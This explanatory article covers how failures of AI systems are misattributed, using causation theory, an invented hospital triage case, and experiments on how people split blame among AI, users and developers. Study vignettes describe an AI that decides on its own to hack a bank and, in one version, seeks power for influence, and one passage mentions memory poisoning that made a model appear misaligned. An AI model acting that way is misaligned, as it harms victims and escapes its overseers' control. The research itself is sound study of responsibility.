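# How misattributing AI failures affects which safety fixes are adopted

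## What does it mean to misattribute an AI failure?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, explanations come from the victim's family, the company that built the system, the organisation that used it, reporters, regulators, and sometimes a court. Misattribution means naming a cause that did not contribute to the harm, or treating one contributing cause as the only one. It could matter for safety because an explanation of an accident usually implies a fix. For example, a hospital will spend money differently if it blames its software than if it blames its nurses.

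In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department with nausea, tiredness and an ache in her jaw. She is having a heart attack. The hospital's AI tool, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, scores her 55 out of 100. The hospital has set the tool to alert a doctor at 70, so no alert sounds. A nurse thinks the woman looks grey, glances at the score and leaves her in the queue. A doctor sees her four hours later, and by then her heart has permanent damage.

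The tool is built around a model, a network trained on past patients' records (the training data) that turns symptoms into a score. The AI system is the whole product, including the model, the screen, the alert, the instructions and the safeguards. "Developer" is a general word for the people or company that built either one. The EU's AI Act, which gives different parties different duties, uses narrower terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name; here that is a software company. A deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system, here the hospital. Some American work uses "deployer" differently. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, it means the company that offers the system. The user is the individual at the screen, here the nurse.

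At least five things went wrong, and each points to a different fix.

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | The fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a heart attack a score of 55 | Provider | Retrain or replace the model |
| The training data held few women with these symptoms | Provider | Collect more representative records |
| Testing covered overall accuracy and never looked at women separately | Provider | Test by patient group before sale |
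| The alert threshold stood at 70 | Hospital | Lower the threshold |
| Nobody overrode the score | Nurse, and the hospital that trained her | Train nurses, or make overriding easier |

### Several true answers

The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains it as a test of whether the victim would have suffered the same harm without the defendant's act. All five entries in the table can pass, so five people could each name a different cause of this injury and all be right. A score of 80 would have set off the alert, and so would a threshold of 50. An override would have sent the woman to a doctor. Better records would probably have raised her score. Testing by sex would have exposed the gap, and could have prevented the injury if the company had then acted on it.

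Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sets out a way to write such cases down. Each factor becomes a variable that equals 1 if it was present and 0 if it was not, and an equation gives the outcome. For the triage case the equation would be

harm = min(low score, high threshold, no override),

which equals 1 only when all three factors do. Set any one of them to 0 and the harm disappears. (The training data and the testing sit further back, among the things that determine the score.)

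The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a clerk had also mistyped the woman's symptoms, so badly that even a perfect model would have scored her low. Then neither the typing error nor the model's flaw passes the test, because the other would still have produced the low score. Lawyers illustrate the problem with two hunters who shoot the same person at the same moment. Halpern describes a measure, from earlier work with Hana Chockler, that handles such cases. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone. Each winning vote has degree 1 in an election won 6–5, but only 1/6 in one won 11–0, because five other votes would have to change first. The typing error and the model's flaw each have degree 1/2. This matters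 when choosing a fix, because retraining the model would not, by itself, have saved this patient.

### Why people name one cause anyway

The but-for causes of an event can be traced back without limit. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive; the child then conceived grows up to commit murder. The murder would not have happened but for the doctor's negligence, yet no court would hold the doctor responsible for it. People have to stop somewhere, so they pick one or two causes and treat the rest as background, which is called cause selection. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, treat cause selection as a problem that comes before any question of proof in AI incidents, where human habits, system failures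 and poor oversight usually combine.

People often name a single condition as the cause of an event. They say that a dropped cigarette caused a fire, for example, and leave out the oxygen. John Stuart Mill thought this practice had no philosophical basis, because the real cause is the whole set of conditions. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed two principles to explain which condition people choose. People favour whatever was abnormal, and they favour deliberate human acts over natural events. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds good experimental support for both.

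Abnormal events include forbidden ones as well as rare ones. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Summers recounts, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Both usually take pens, but only the assistant is allowed to. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, even though both had done the same thing. Similarly, people count a failure to act as a cause when some norm called for the act.

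In the nurse's case, two hospitals with different policies would identify different causes given the same patient, score and delay. If a hospital requires nurses to check every low score by hand, her failure to override will look like the cause. If it tells them to trust the tool, her failure will look like background, and people will focus on the model or the threshold instead.

This need not be irrational. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Knobe argue that selecting causes this way is useful because it picks out good places to intervene. To keep pens on the desk, it makes more sense to stop the professor from breaking the rule than to stop the assistant from following it. If they are right, asking what caused something is partly asking what to change, and ordinary judgment already leans towards sensible fixes.

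However, after reviewing the experiments in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward concludes that people sometimes select causes they should not if their goal is to find the best intervention. The triage case suggests how this could happen. The nurse may have broken a rule, which makes her stand out, while the threshold was an ordinary setting that nobody noticed. If nurses see two hundred low scores in a shift, telling them to be more careful will probably help less than moving the threshold.

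The best fix for an AI failure may lie outside the part of the system that caused it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for reviewing failures of clinical AI and tries it on five illustrative cases. In one, a language model recommends refilling methotrexate, an arthritis drug, at a daily dose, when it should have flagged daily dosing as a dangerous error. Although the model was plainly wrong, none of the corrective actions involves retraining it. They are an automatic check on dose frequency, verification of the patient's medication records, a warning, pharmacist review and monitoring of similar refills.

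### Cause, blame, fault and liability

Blame is a moral judgment about a person or organisation. Fault is a legal finding that someone's conduct was wrongful, and liability is the duty to pay. People often use these words and "cause" interchangeably, but in the triage case each of the four can apply without the others.

Suppose the nurse was new and her managers had told her that the tool outperformed experienced staff. Her failure to override still contributed to the injury, but few people would blame her much. Halpern makes the same point with a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. On his account, blame depends on what a person knew or should have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, and none knows who has the live ones. Only one of them caused the death, but each has a degree of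 blame of 1/10.

A party can also be at fault without having caused the harm. Suppose the provider had a duty to test its system by sex and didn't, but the only available test records were too sparse for the test to have revealed the problem. The provider breached its duty, but the breach didn't change the outcome. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harms in systems of several AI agents, has a separate finding for such cases, which holds the party responsible for the breach but not for the outcome. A report that must name a single culprit cannot record this finding.

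Liability is an even looser guide to what caused a failure. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's carelessness without having been careless, so the hospital may pay for the nurse's lapse. Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. A defendant also need not be the only cause. In Anglo-American law, when several wrongdoers contribute to one injury, each can ordinarily be liable for all of it. A judgment against the hospital would therefore settle who pays without establishing that the threshold was *the* cause, so court awards can mislead people about what needs fixing.

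### Three ways to be wrong

The most obvious error is to blame something that did not cause the failure. Say the hospital announces that the model misjudged the patient, but engineers later find in the logs that the model scored her at 85 and a software fault blocked the alert. Retraining the model would do nothing for the next patient. Engineers also face this problem in practice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change as they run, cites a study in which tampered entries in a shared memory made the model appear misaligned, meaning that it had bad aims of its own. Operators who believe that may retrain the model when they should quarantine the memory.

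A subtler error is to treat one real cause as the only cause. "The nurse failed to override" may be true, but it is a mistake to say it if the speaker means that nothing else needs attention. The line is not sharp, because every account of a failure leaves some causes out, and nearly every accident report would count as misattribution if that were enough. A workable test is whether the account rules out other contributing causes or only emphasizes one. Mui and colleagues try to keep the others in view by recording four things for each event: what triggered it, how the risk arose, how care suffered and what should change. For one kind of triage failure, the trigger is a bystander's reassurance, the mechanism is the AI's tendency to anchor on it, and the result is a priority that is too low. The fixes are to test the AI with such reassurances and add safeguards that escalate the case. They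 describe blaming only the AI or only the clinician as a false choice.

People can also identify the right cause of a failure but blame the wrong party. For example, newspapers may attack a software company over a threshold that everyone agrees was too high, when the hospital chose the setting. This mistake still matters for fixes, since the company may have no power to change the setting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the reverse, in which the model is blamed and the people and institutions behind it escape blame. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, share that worry but add that blame aimed at a machine can still be informative. A patient who complains that "the system"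 overruled her doctor may be wrong about who is responsible but still have noticed that somebody took a decision away from the doctor.

### How anyone could know

Anyone who calls an account of an AI failure mistaken is claiming to know the cause better than the person who gave it. They need evidence from outside the account to support that claim. Showing that the person had something to gain, or that most people in a survey blamed someone else, is not enough.

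A lawsuit that Killoran and Park discuss shows the difficulty. Families of dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that its nH Predict algorithm denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made every coverage decision and used the tool only as a guide. The two sides disagree about whether the algorithm's output was a but-for cause of the denials. Without records of how reviewers used the scores, outsiders can only guess whether either account is a misattribution.

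Records can help identify the cause of a failure, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one log can support several causal explanations, and that the last visible error, in this case the nurse's, may only reveal an earlier one. A stronger method is to rerun the case with one thing changed. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents that does this where possible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. It labels failures it cannot pin down as "multi-cause" or "unknown". For the triage tool, engineers could rerun the same record with a retrained model and, separately, with a threshold of 50, but they could not rerun the nurse's decision.

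Agreement among experts is weaker evidence of what caused a failure. Two reviewers classified the five cases in Mui and colleagues' paper and agreed on all 20 judgments, but both had co-written the paper, and two people can read a record the same way and both be wrong. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that missing logs or an unknown model version may limit what a review can conclude about causes. For many real incidents, the cause will have to be recorded as "unknown", and then nobody can say that the public misattributed the failure.

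### From a mistaken account to a bad fix

The idea that misattribution makes AI less safe is a claim about a chain of events:

failure → public account → preferred fix → adopted fix → result

The public account is the explanation that news reports, officials and companies give the public. In the triage case, reporters might write that a nurse ignored a dying woman. Readers and health officials would then want better-trained nurses, and the hospital would buy a training course. Six months later, another woman with an aching jaw could score 55, still below the unchanged threshold of 70.

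Any step in that story could fail to lead to the next. Readers may blame the nurse and still want stricter rules for software. The hospital may choose its fix by cost or on its lawyers' advice, whatever the newspapers print. Even a correct account can lead to a bad fix if the hospital lowers the threshold so far that constant alarms make staff stop listening. The hospital could also arrive at a good fix after unfairly blaming its nurse, because a second nurse on the desk may well catch the next low score, whatever produced it.

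## How do people divide blame among the AI system, its user and its developer?

Experiments can test whether readers would actually blame the nurse. Psychologists write a short story, called a vignette, about a failure and ask people to score how much each party caused the harm and how much blame it deserves. Then they change a detail and see whether the scores change. The results so far conflict. In some experiments people mostly blame the AI system, and in others the person working with it.

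### A hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado used the same crime in all five of their studies. A widely used AI system breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown has asked the system to "generate money quickly". He never mentions hacking, which the AI chooses by itself. Participants from an online panel in Britain and the United States scored Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party, a graded version of the but-for test.

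Fifty people read this version. On average, they gave the AI 80.4 for causing the losses and 78.4 for blame, and gave Brown 42.2 and 45.0. When people explained their scores, 26% of the answers referred to intentions or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms.

In the second study, Carro and Lagnado varied how much Brown decided. About 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating Zonda's accounts. In the second, he only asks for money, as before. In the third, he only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI begins to seek power, reasons that money would increase its influence, and hacks the bank on its own initiative.

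| What Brown decided | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Only the goal | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The order reversed when Brown chose the hacking, even though the AI still carried out the crime. The last two rows are almost identical, with Brown getting about as much blame for talking about his plans as for asking the AI to make money. The scores changed only with who had chosen to break the law, so people didn't keep moving blame to the AI as it took over more of the decisions.

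When Brown ordered the hacking, people gave him nearly twice as much blame as the AI, even though their but-for estimates for the two were about the same. They put the chance of the losses at 24 out of 100 without Brown and 22 out of 100 without the AI. This is an example of cause selection, because people saw both as necessary causes but still singled out Brown.

The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown broke into the bank himself. When the AI told him to infiltrate the accounts, people scored Brown at 84 for causing the losses and the AI at 56. When it told him only to generate money, they scored him at 93 and the AI at 27.

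People rated the human as more of a cause than the AI when each played the same role. They gave Brown 51 for a vague request for money that led the AI to hack the bank, but gave the AI only 27 when it made the request and Brown did the hacking. For deciding to hack the bank, they gave the AI 80 and Brown 93. Carro and Lagnado suspect that this reflects autonomy, because a person ordered to rob a bank can refuse, while people may think of an AI as bound by its instructions. But the swapped story is much stranger than the original, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and some readers may not have taken that seriously.

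### Adding the developer

Real failures usually involve a company as well, so the fourth study (159 people) added a developer that had acted irresponsibly. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer's tests have shown that the AI can identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the developer releases it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where Brown only asks for money, the developer has not done adequate security tests.

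People scored the developer at 78 for causing the losses in the first version and 82 in the second, which is high for a party so far from the crime. In the second version, they scored the AI at 73 for causing the losses and Brown at 38. Their blame scores in that version were 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown. Whether the developer had ignored a warning or had never looked for one made little difference.

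Adding a developer to the story seems to have reduced the blame placed on Brown but not on the AI. Where Brown had only asked for money, his score for cause was 13 points lower than in the study without a developer, and his blame score fell by about as much. The AI's scores did not change significantly. Brown's drop is surprising because he is more careless in the new story, where he leaves the AI running unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping. The evidence for this shift is modest. Both drops only just reached statistical significance (p = .040 and p = .044), and they come from comparing two separate studies, whose participants had average ages of 38 and 46, rather than from randomly assigning people to a story with or without a developer. Where Brown had ordered the hacking, adding the developer did not significantly change anyone's score for cause or blame.

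This study also contains the clearest sign that people do not mean "but-for cause" when they score causes. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, participants thought the losses were more likely than not to have happened without him (59 out of 100) but unlikely to have happened without the AI (24). Yet they gave Brown, the party they considered least necessary, the highest score for causing the losses (86, compared with 54 for the AI).

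In their fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out by retrieving credentials and transferring the money. When Brown had only asked for money, people gave the tool 78 for cause, the model 69 and Brown 25, half of what he got when the story described a single AI. They scored the component nearest the theft highest, even though an engineer trying to prevent another theft might well start with the model that planned it. When Brown had ordered the hacking, he got 89, and the two components' scores did not differ reliably. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI lowered its score for cause from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the score of the language model alone. The two components average about 73.5, so the paper probably overstates the drop.

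When people blame "the AI", they may partly be blaming the people who made it. Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, had 501 people sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app. The participants then imagined that they had trusted the app about a mushroom and given the mushroom to a friend, who fell ill. On a scale from 1 to 7, they blamed themselves most (4.74), then the AI (4.63), its developers (4.27) and the friend (3.70). Those who blamed the AI more also tended to blame the developers more (r = .63). Blame for the AI was unrelated to self-blame (r = .01), so there was little sign that people blamed the app to spare themselves.

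### When the human comes off worse

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) at the University of Melbourne found an effect in the opposite direction. Their paper, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, describes four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. An internal audit finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member made it. Half of the participants read that the team is a human employee and an AI system, and half that it is two human employees.

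In every study, people held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. For example, 602 people judged an "Employee 1" whose team had either falsified clients' finances or put the wrong numbers on some files. They rated Employee 1's responsibility at about 65 in both cases when the partner was an AI, against 51 and 54 when the partner was a human colleague. The effect also appeared when people imagined being on the team themselves. In one study, 296 people rated their own responsibility at 59 with an AI partner and 48 with a human one.

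Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the right answer because the story gives no reason to suspect either partner. But a reader could reasonably assume that the employee could overrule the software but not the reverse, so the shift towards blaming the human doesn't prove that people got the cause wrong. If the model did make the mistake, however, a bank that blames its loan officer will learn the wrong lesson, as Nyilasy and colleagues warn.

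*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can step in. Either can be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve away, so both have made a mistake.

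When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's blame on a 100-point scale, while being human added 2. When both drivers made a mistake, people judged the human more harshly in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied widely between studies.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
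|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues predict that the public and juries will go too easy on carmakers after such crashes, and suggest that federal law, rather than the courts, should set safety standards. The last row supports that prediction only weakly. In this sample, the largest and most representative, blame was about 68.5 for the human and 65.9 for the machine. Although 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the human more, a jury that felt this way would still blame the carmaker heavily.

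A year later, Awad and two new co-authors reported what looks like the opposite result, that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*). They gave stories about crashes to 198 people in one study and 317 in another. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about machine drivers.

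### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks how free to act people thought the AI was. Carro and Lagnado told their readers that the AI had decided on the hacking autonomously. Nyilasy and colleagues left the division of decisions open, and their readers filled the gap by assuming that the human had more freedom. On a scale where 50 would mean equal autonomy, people placed the employee at about 70 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility in that study, so more than half of the effect needs another explanation. (How much of a mind people saw in the AI did not account for it.)

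Other work supports the idea that an AI's autonomy affects who gets blamed. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed drivers and soldiers more than they blamed those who used a self-driving car or handed their duties to a robot soldier. As the humans became less involved, blame moved to other parties. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible when the AI worked under supervision, and held the other people and companies associated with the AI more responsible when it was fully autonomous.

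However, blame does not shift steadily from the user to the manufacturer as a system becomes more autonomous. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* describes a survey on surgical robots that, unusually, let people blame the hospital as well as the surgeon and the manufacturer. When the surgeon made the decisions, 48.9% of answers named the surgeon. When the robot carried out a surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4% named the manufacturer. But when the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again named most often (39.5%), followed by the manufacturer (25.1%) and the hospital (21.3%). *Not in Control, but Liable?*, a study with participants from China and South Korea, found that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a crash than ordinary taxi passengers, even though they did not think the occupants had more control over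 the car. They did, however, expect the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used a driverless car.

Calling a device AI seems to be enough to make people share responsibility between it and its user, even when they also describe it as a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that only gives warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. After a crash, people rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one on a 200-point scale of agreement, and the driver 28 points less responsible. The driver's rating was still 68 points above the assistant's. People gave the assistant more credit than blame, rating it 86 points higher when the car avoided the crash than when it crashed. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. In a second experiment,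 which removed AI from the story, another 194 people gave an active warning device no more responsibility than an inactive one. The driver's average rating did fall by 17 points in this experiment, but the main analysis found no reliable effect, so the contrast between the two experiments is clearer for the device than for the driver.

Who broke a norm matters at least as much as who was free to act. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied humans and machines that act independently of each other in driving, medicine and war. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and breaking a norm raised blame no more for humans than for machines. This agrees with the results from Awad and colleagues' stories in which only one driver makes a mistake, and with the hacked bank case, where Brown was blamed much less for an innocent request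 for money than for an order to steal.

People seem to lean towards blaming the human when norms don't distinguish between the human and the AI. In the harsher car stories, both drivers have failed, and when Brown orders the hacking, he and the AI both take part in a crime. In the loan stories, either member of the team could have made the mistake. People may also apply different norms to humans and AI systems. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

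Closeness to the harm affects blame less than one might expect. It could explain why people scored the agentic tool above the language model that directed it, and why Mara and colleagues' participants blamed themselves and the app more than the developers. But the negligent developer in the bank story scored 82 despite being far from the theft. In the car stories where both drivers fail, having the last chance to prevent the crash changed a driver's score by only a few points, and not always upwards. Closeness may determine which of two otherwise similar parties gets more blame, but a broken norm or a deliberate choice can easily outweigh it.

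Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people judge an AI differently when it is a teammate than when it is a tool or acts alone, because a team makes them think about roles and about who is in charge. That is plausible, and it would fit with Meier and colleagues' finding that humans and machines fare alike when they act independently. But the bank hacking and the loan mistakes differ in many ways besides teamwork. To isolate its effect, a study would need two versions of the same story that differ only in whether the AI and the human decide together or one acts after the other.

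Some of the conflict comes from the scales. Carro and Lagnado scored each party separately, so everyone could get a high score. In three of their four studies, Nyilasy and colleagues used a fixed-sum scale, a slider with the human at one end and the partner at the other, so that any responsibility taken from one went to the other. The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose one converts the bank scores for cause into shares of the total, for the version where Brown only asks for money:

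| | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no developer in the story | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Share of the total | 39% | 61% | – |
| Score, with the developer | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Share of the total | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's blame score but cut its share of the total blame by more than a third. A fixed-sum scale would therefore have hidden the finding that the developer takes blame only from the user. Separate scores are suited to judging how badly each party behaved, while shares are suited to deciding how much each should pay.

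People sometimes blame one party less when they blame another more, even when no slider forces them to. In Meier and colleagues' third study, blame for one party reduced blame for the other, but Mara and colleagues found no such trade-off between the app and its user. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment about the military in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. This counts against the worry that adding a machine makes responsibility vanish, although it does not settle which team member should be held responsible.

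When Nyilasy and colleagues describe a person working with an AI as "more responsible", they mean more responsible than a person working with a human colleague, not always more responsible than the AI. In their first study, which had 302 participants, people gave themselves 47.8 out of 100 with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one, both below the midpoint.

The two driving papers differ in a similar way. Awad and colleagues asked each participant about both drivers in the same car, while Franklin and colleagues asked about only one driver. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of blame between people in authority and their subordinates, raises the possibility that this choice matters, because people who have just read about a harm want someone to blame and may blame the only candidate they are given. Franklin and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people hold machines to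 a higher standard of driving. Their participants expected the machines to make more mistakes, so disappointed expectations do not explain the blame.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. When Awad and colleagues described a fully automated car, people gave the machine a blame rating of 75.6. The rating fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to monitor the machine, and to 48.5 when the human drove and the machine monitored. People may well be stricter with a machine that drives alone but more lenient when a human in the car can share the blame.

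Blame also depended on how hard the situation was. In Franklin and colleagues' second study, participants gave human and machine drivers an average blame rating of about 73 out of 100 per story for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Franklin and colleagues describe the gap between humans and machines as small on this scale. Whether the driver was a human or a machine therefore mattered less to participants than whether anyone could have been expected to avoid the crash.

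### Blame for training data

None of these experiments asked people how much they blamed the training data. Franklin and colleagues mention data sets and data scientists among those who might share a machine's blame, but they measured blame only for the driver. In Mara and colleagues' study, one explanation showed users example images similar to the mushroom, a technique that can use images from a model's training data. But participants could assign blame only to themselves, the app, its developers and the friend.

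There is therefore little evidence on whether the public overlooks bad data. The results for other parties suggest two opposing guesses. A data set cannot break a norm, so people might pass over it and blame whoever collected or chose it, much as they blamed the developer who skipped tests. Alternatively, naming the data as a separate part of the system might draw blame to it. When Carro and Lagnado named the agentic tool, people blamed it more than they blamed the language model.

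The triage case would be a reasonable test. Researchers could tell all participants that the model had learned from records of too few women, then vary whether the list they scored for blame included the records, the company that supplied them, or only the provider. People who gave the records a low score and the provider a high one might still support collecting better records, since the provider would have to do it. Without that experiment, it is hard to say whether public blame makes repairs to training data more or less likely.

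### What short stories leave out

Researchers decide what happens in a vignette, and Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution so that readers would have little to dispute. Participants could weigh the facts oddly, but they could not discover that the bank's logs contradicted the account or that Brown was lying about his request. Real cases often involve disputes over what happened, such as whether UnitedHealth's reviewers or its algorithm decided to deny care. Testing whether people can identify a cause requires an experiment in which someone has measured the true cause.

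The researchers also choose who can be blamed. Brown's score depended on whether the story named a developer or divided the AI into parts, and a newspaper makes the same choice when it decides whom to mention. The bank stories left out several candidates. For instance, nobody could blame the bank, Zonda, for its weak security, although the AI got in through flaws in its systems.

Participants know that nobody was really hurt, and Awad and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether this matters. Where hypothetical and real responses differ, they differ mostly in what people say they would do themselves, and less in how they judge others. That is reassuring for studies that ask people to judge strangers in cars, but less so for the finding that people accept extra blame when their own partner is an AI. A real loan officer who might lose her job could easily answer differently from a participant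 who imagines admitting a mistake at an invented bank. *Hiding Behind Machines* raises the opposite concern and concludes that people may evade punishment by delegating to artificial agents.

Participants also judge alone, after a minute or two of reading, whereas after a real crash people see photographs of the victim, read opinion columns and hear what their friends think. Franklin and colleagues expect these influences to magnify small differences, because journalists share the public's leanings and people tend to adopt the majority view around them. They did not test this, and strong coverage could just as well reverse a difference of two or three points.

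Even the best-supported numbers may not generalize. All of Carro and Lagnado's results come from one crime at one bank, and all of Nyilasy and colleagues' come from loan processing. Awad and colleagues collected the data for their first three studies in 2016 and 2017, before most people had used a chatbot. If blame depends on how much freedom people think an AI has, blame has probably shifted as people have watched AI systems carry out longer tasks by themselves.

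Finally, blame scores don't show what people would do about a failure. Nyilasy and colleagues measured how responsible people said someone was, but not whether they would report a mistake, accept a penalty or compensate a customer. Mara and colleagues propose to test whether blaming developers is associated with wanting to sue them. Carro and Lagnado did not ask what should change at Zonda, so a participant who gave the AI 80 for causing the losses could still have thought that the bank needed better security.

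## How can these judgments be checked against the actual cause?

To show that a blame score is wrong, someone has to measure the cause separately. Researchers have tried to calculate how much of the outcome was decided by the person working with a system. They have also tried to find the step that made a task fail when AI agents (language models that plan and carry out tasks with tools) were doing the work.

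### How much did the human decide?

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate the human share of responsibility. If an observer could predict everything a person does from the machine's output alone, the person adds nothing and their share is zero. The share grows as the person's actions become harder to predict from that output.

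The model measures uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. The entropy of a choice X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each option. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. When a machine makes a recommendation Y and a human takes the final action X, the human's responsibility is

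Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the human's action before anyone sees the recommendation. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the recommendation together.

Suppose the triage tool marks half of all patients as urgent, and the nurse overrides it for one patient in ten, equally often in each direction. She still sends half of all patients straight to a doctor, so the entropy of her decisions, H(X), is 1 bit. Knowing the tool's recommendation lets someone predict her decision correctly 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Her responsibility is the ratio of the two, 47%. It would be 0% if she never overrode the tool and 100% if she ignored it.

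The result measures how independent the nurse's decisions were of the tool's output. It differs from the share of decisions she changed, which is only 10%, and it doesn't measure whether she helped. A nurse who tossed a coin for every patient would score 100%. One who always did the opposite of what the tool recommended would score 0%, because the tool's output would still determine what she did.

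The measure also serves a different purpose from the but-for test. A nurse who always follows the tool has a responsibility of 0, yet her override would have saved the woman with the heart attack. Douer and Meyer decided against the 1/(N+1) measure that Halpern describes because it evaluates one known past event, and they wanted to help designers predict how much a person will contribute on average. A hospital can treat a score near 0 as a sign that having a nurse approve every decision is a weak safeguard, but can't use it to establish what caused one patient's injury.

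### Do people know their own share?

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Some students had a harder task than others because the heights of good and defective items overlapped more. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified about 87% of items correctly and one that classified about 69% correctly.

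The predicted share below is the model's estimate for someone who uses the system as well as possible. The measured share is based on what the students did, and the last column shows how they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
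| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The ratings rise and fall with the measured shares, so the students had a fair idea of when they were contributing more, but they were worse at knowing when they should contribute less. Students with the hard task and the accurate system contributed almost four times the ideal share, and they would have done better by copying the light every time.

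Blame usually comes from onlookers, though, so Douer and Meyer repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students, one working while the other watched (*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 2020). The workers' measured share was 81% with the weaker system and 49% with the accurate one. Workers rated their contribution at 4.5 and 2.5, and observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so the observers saw less difference between the two systems.

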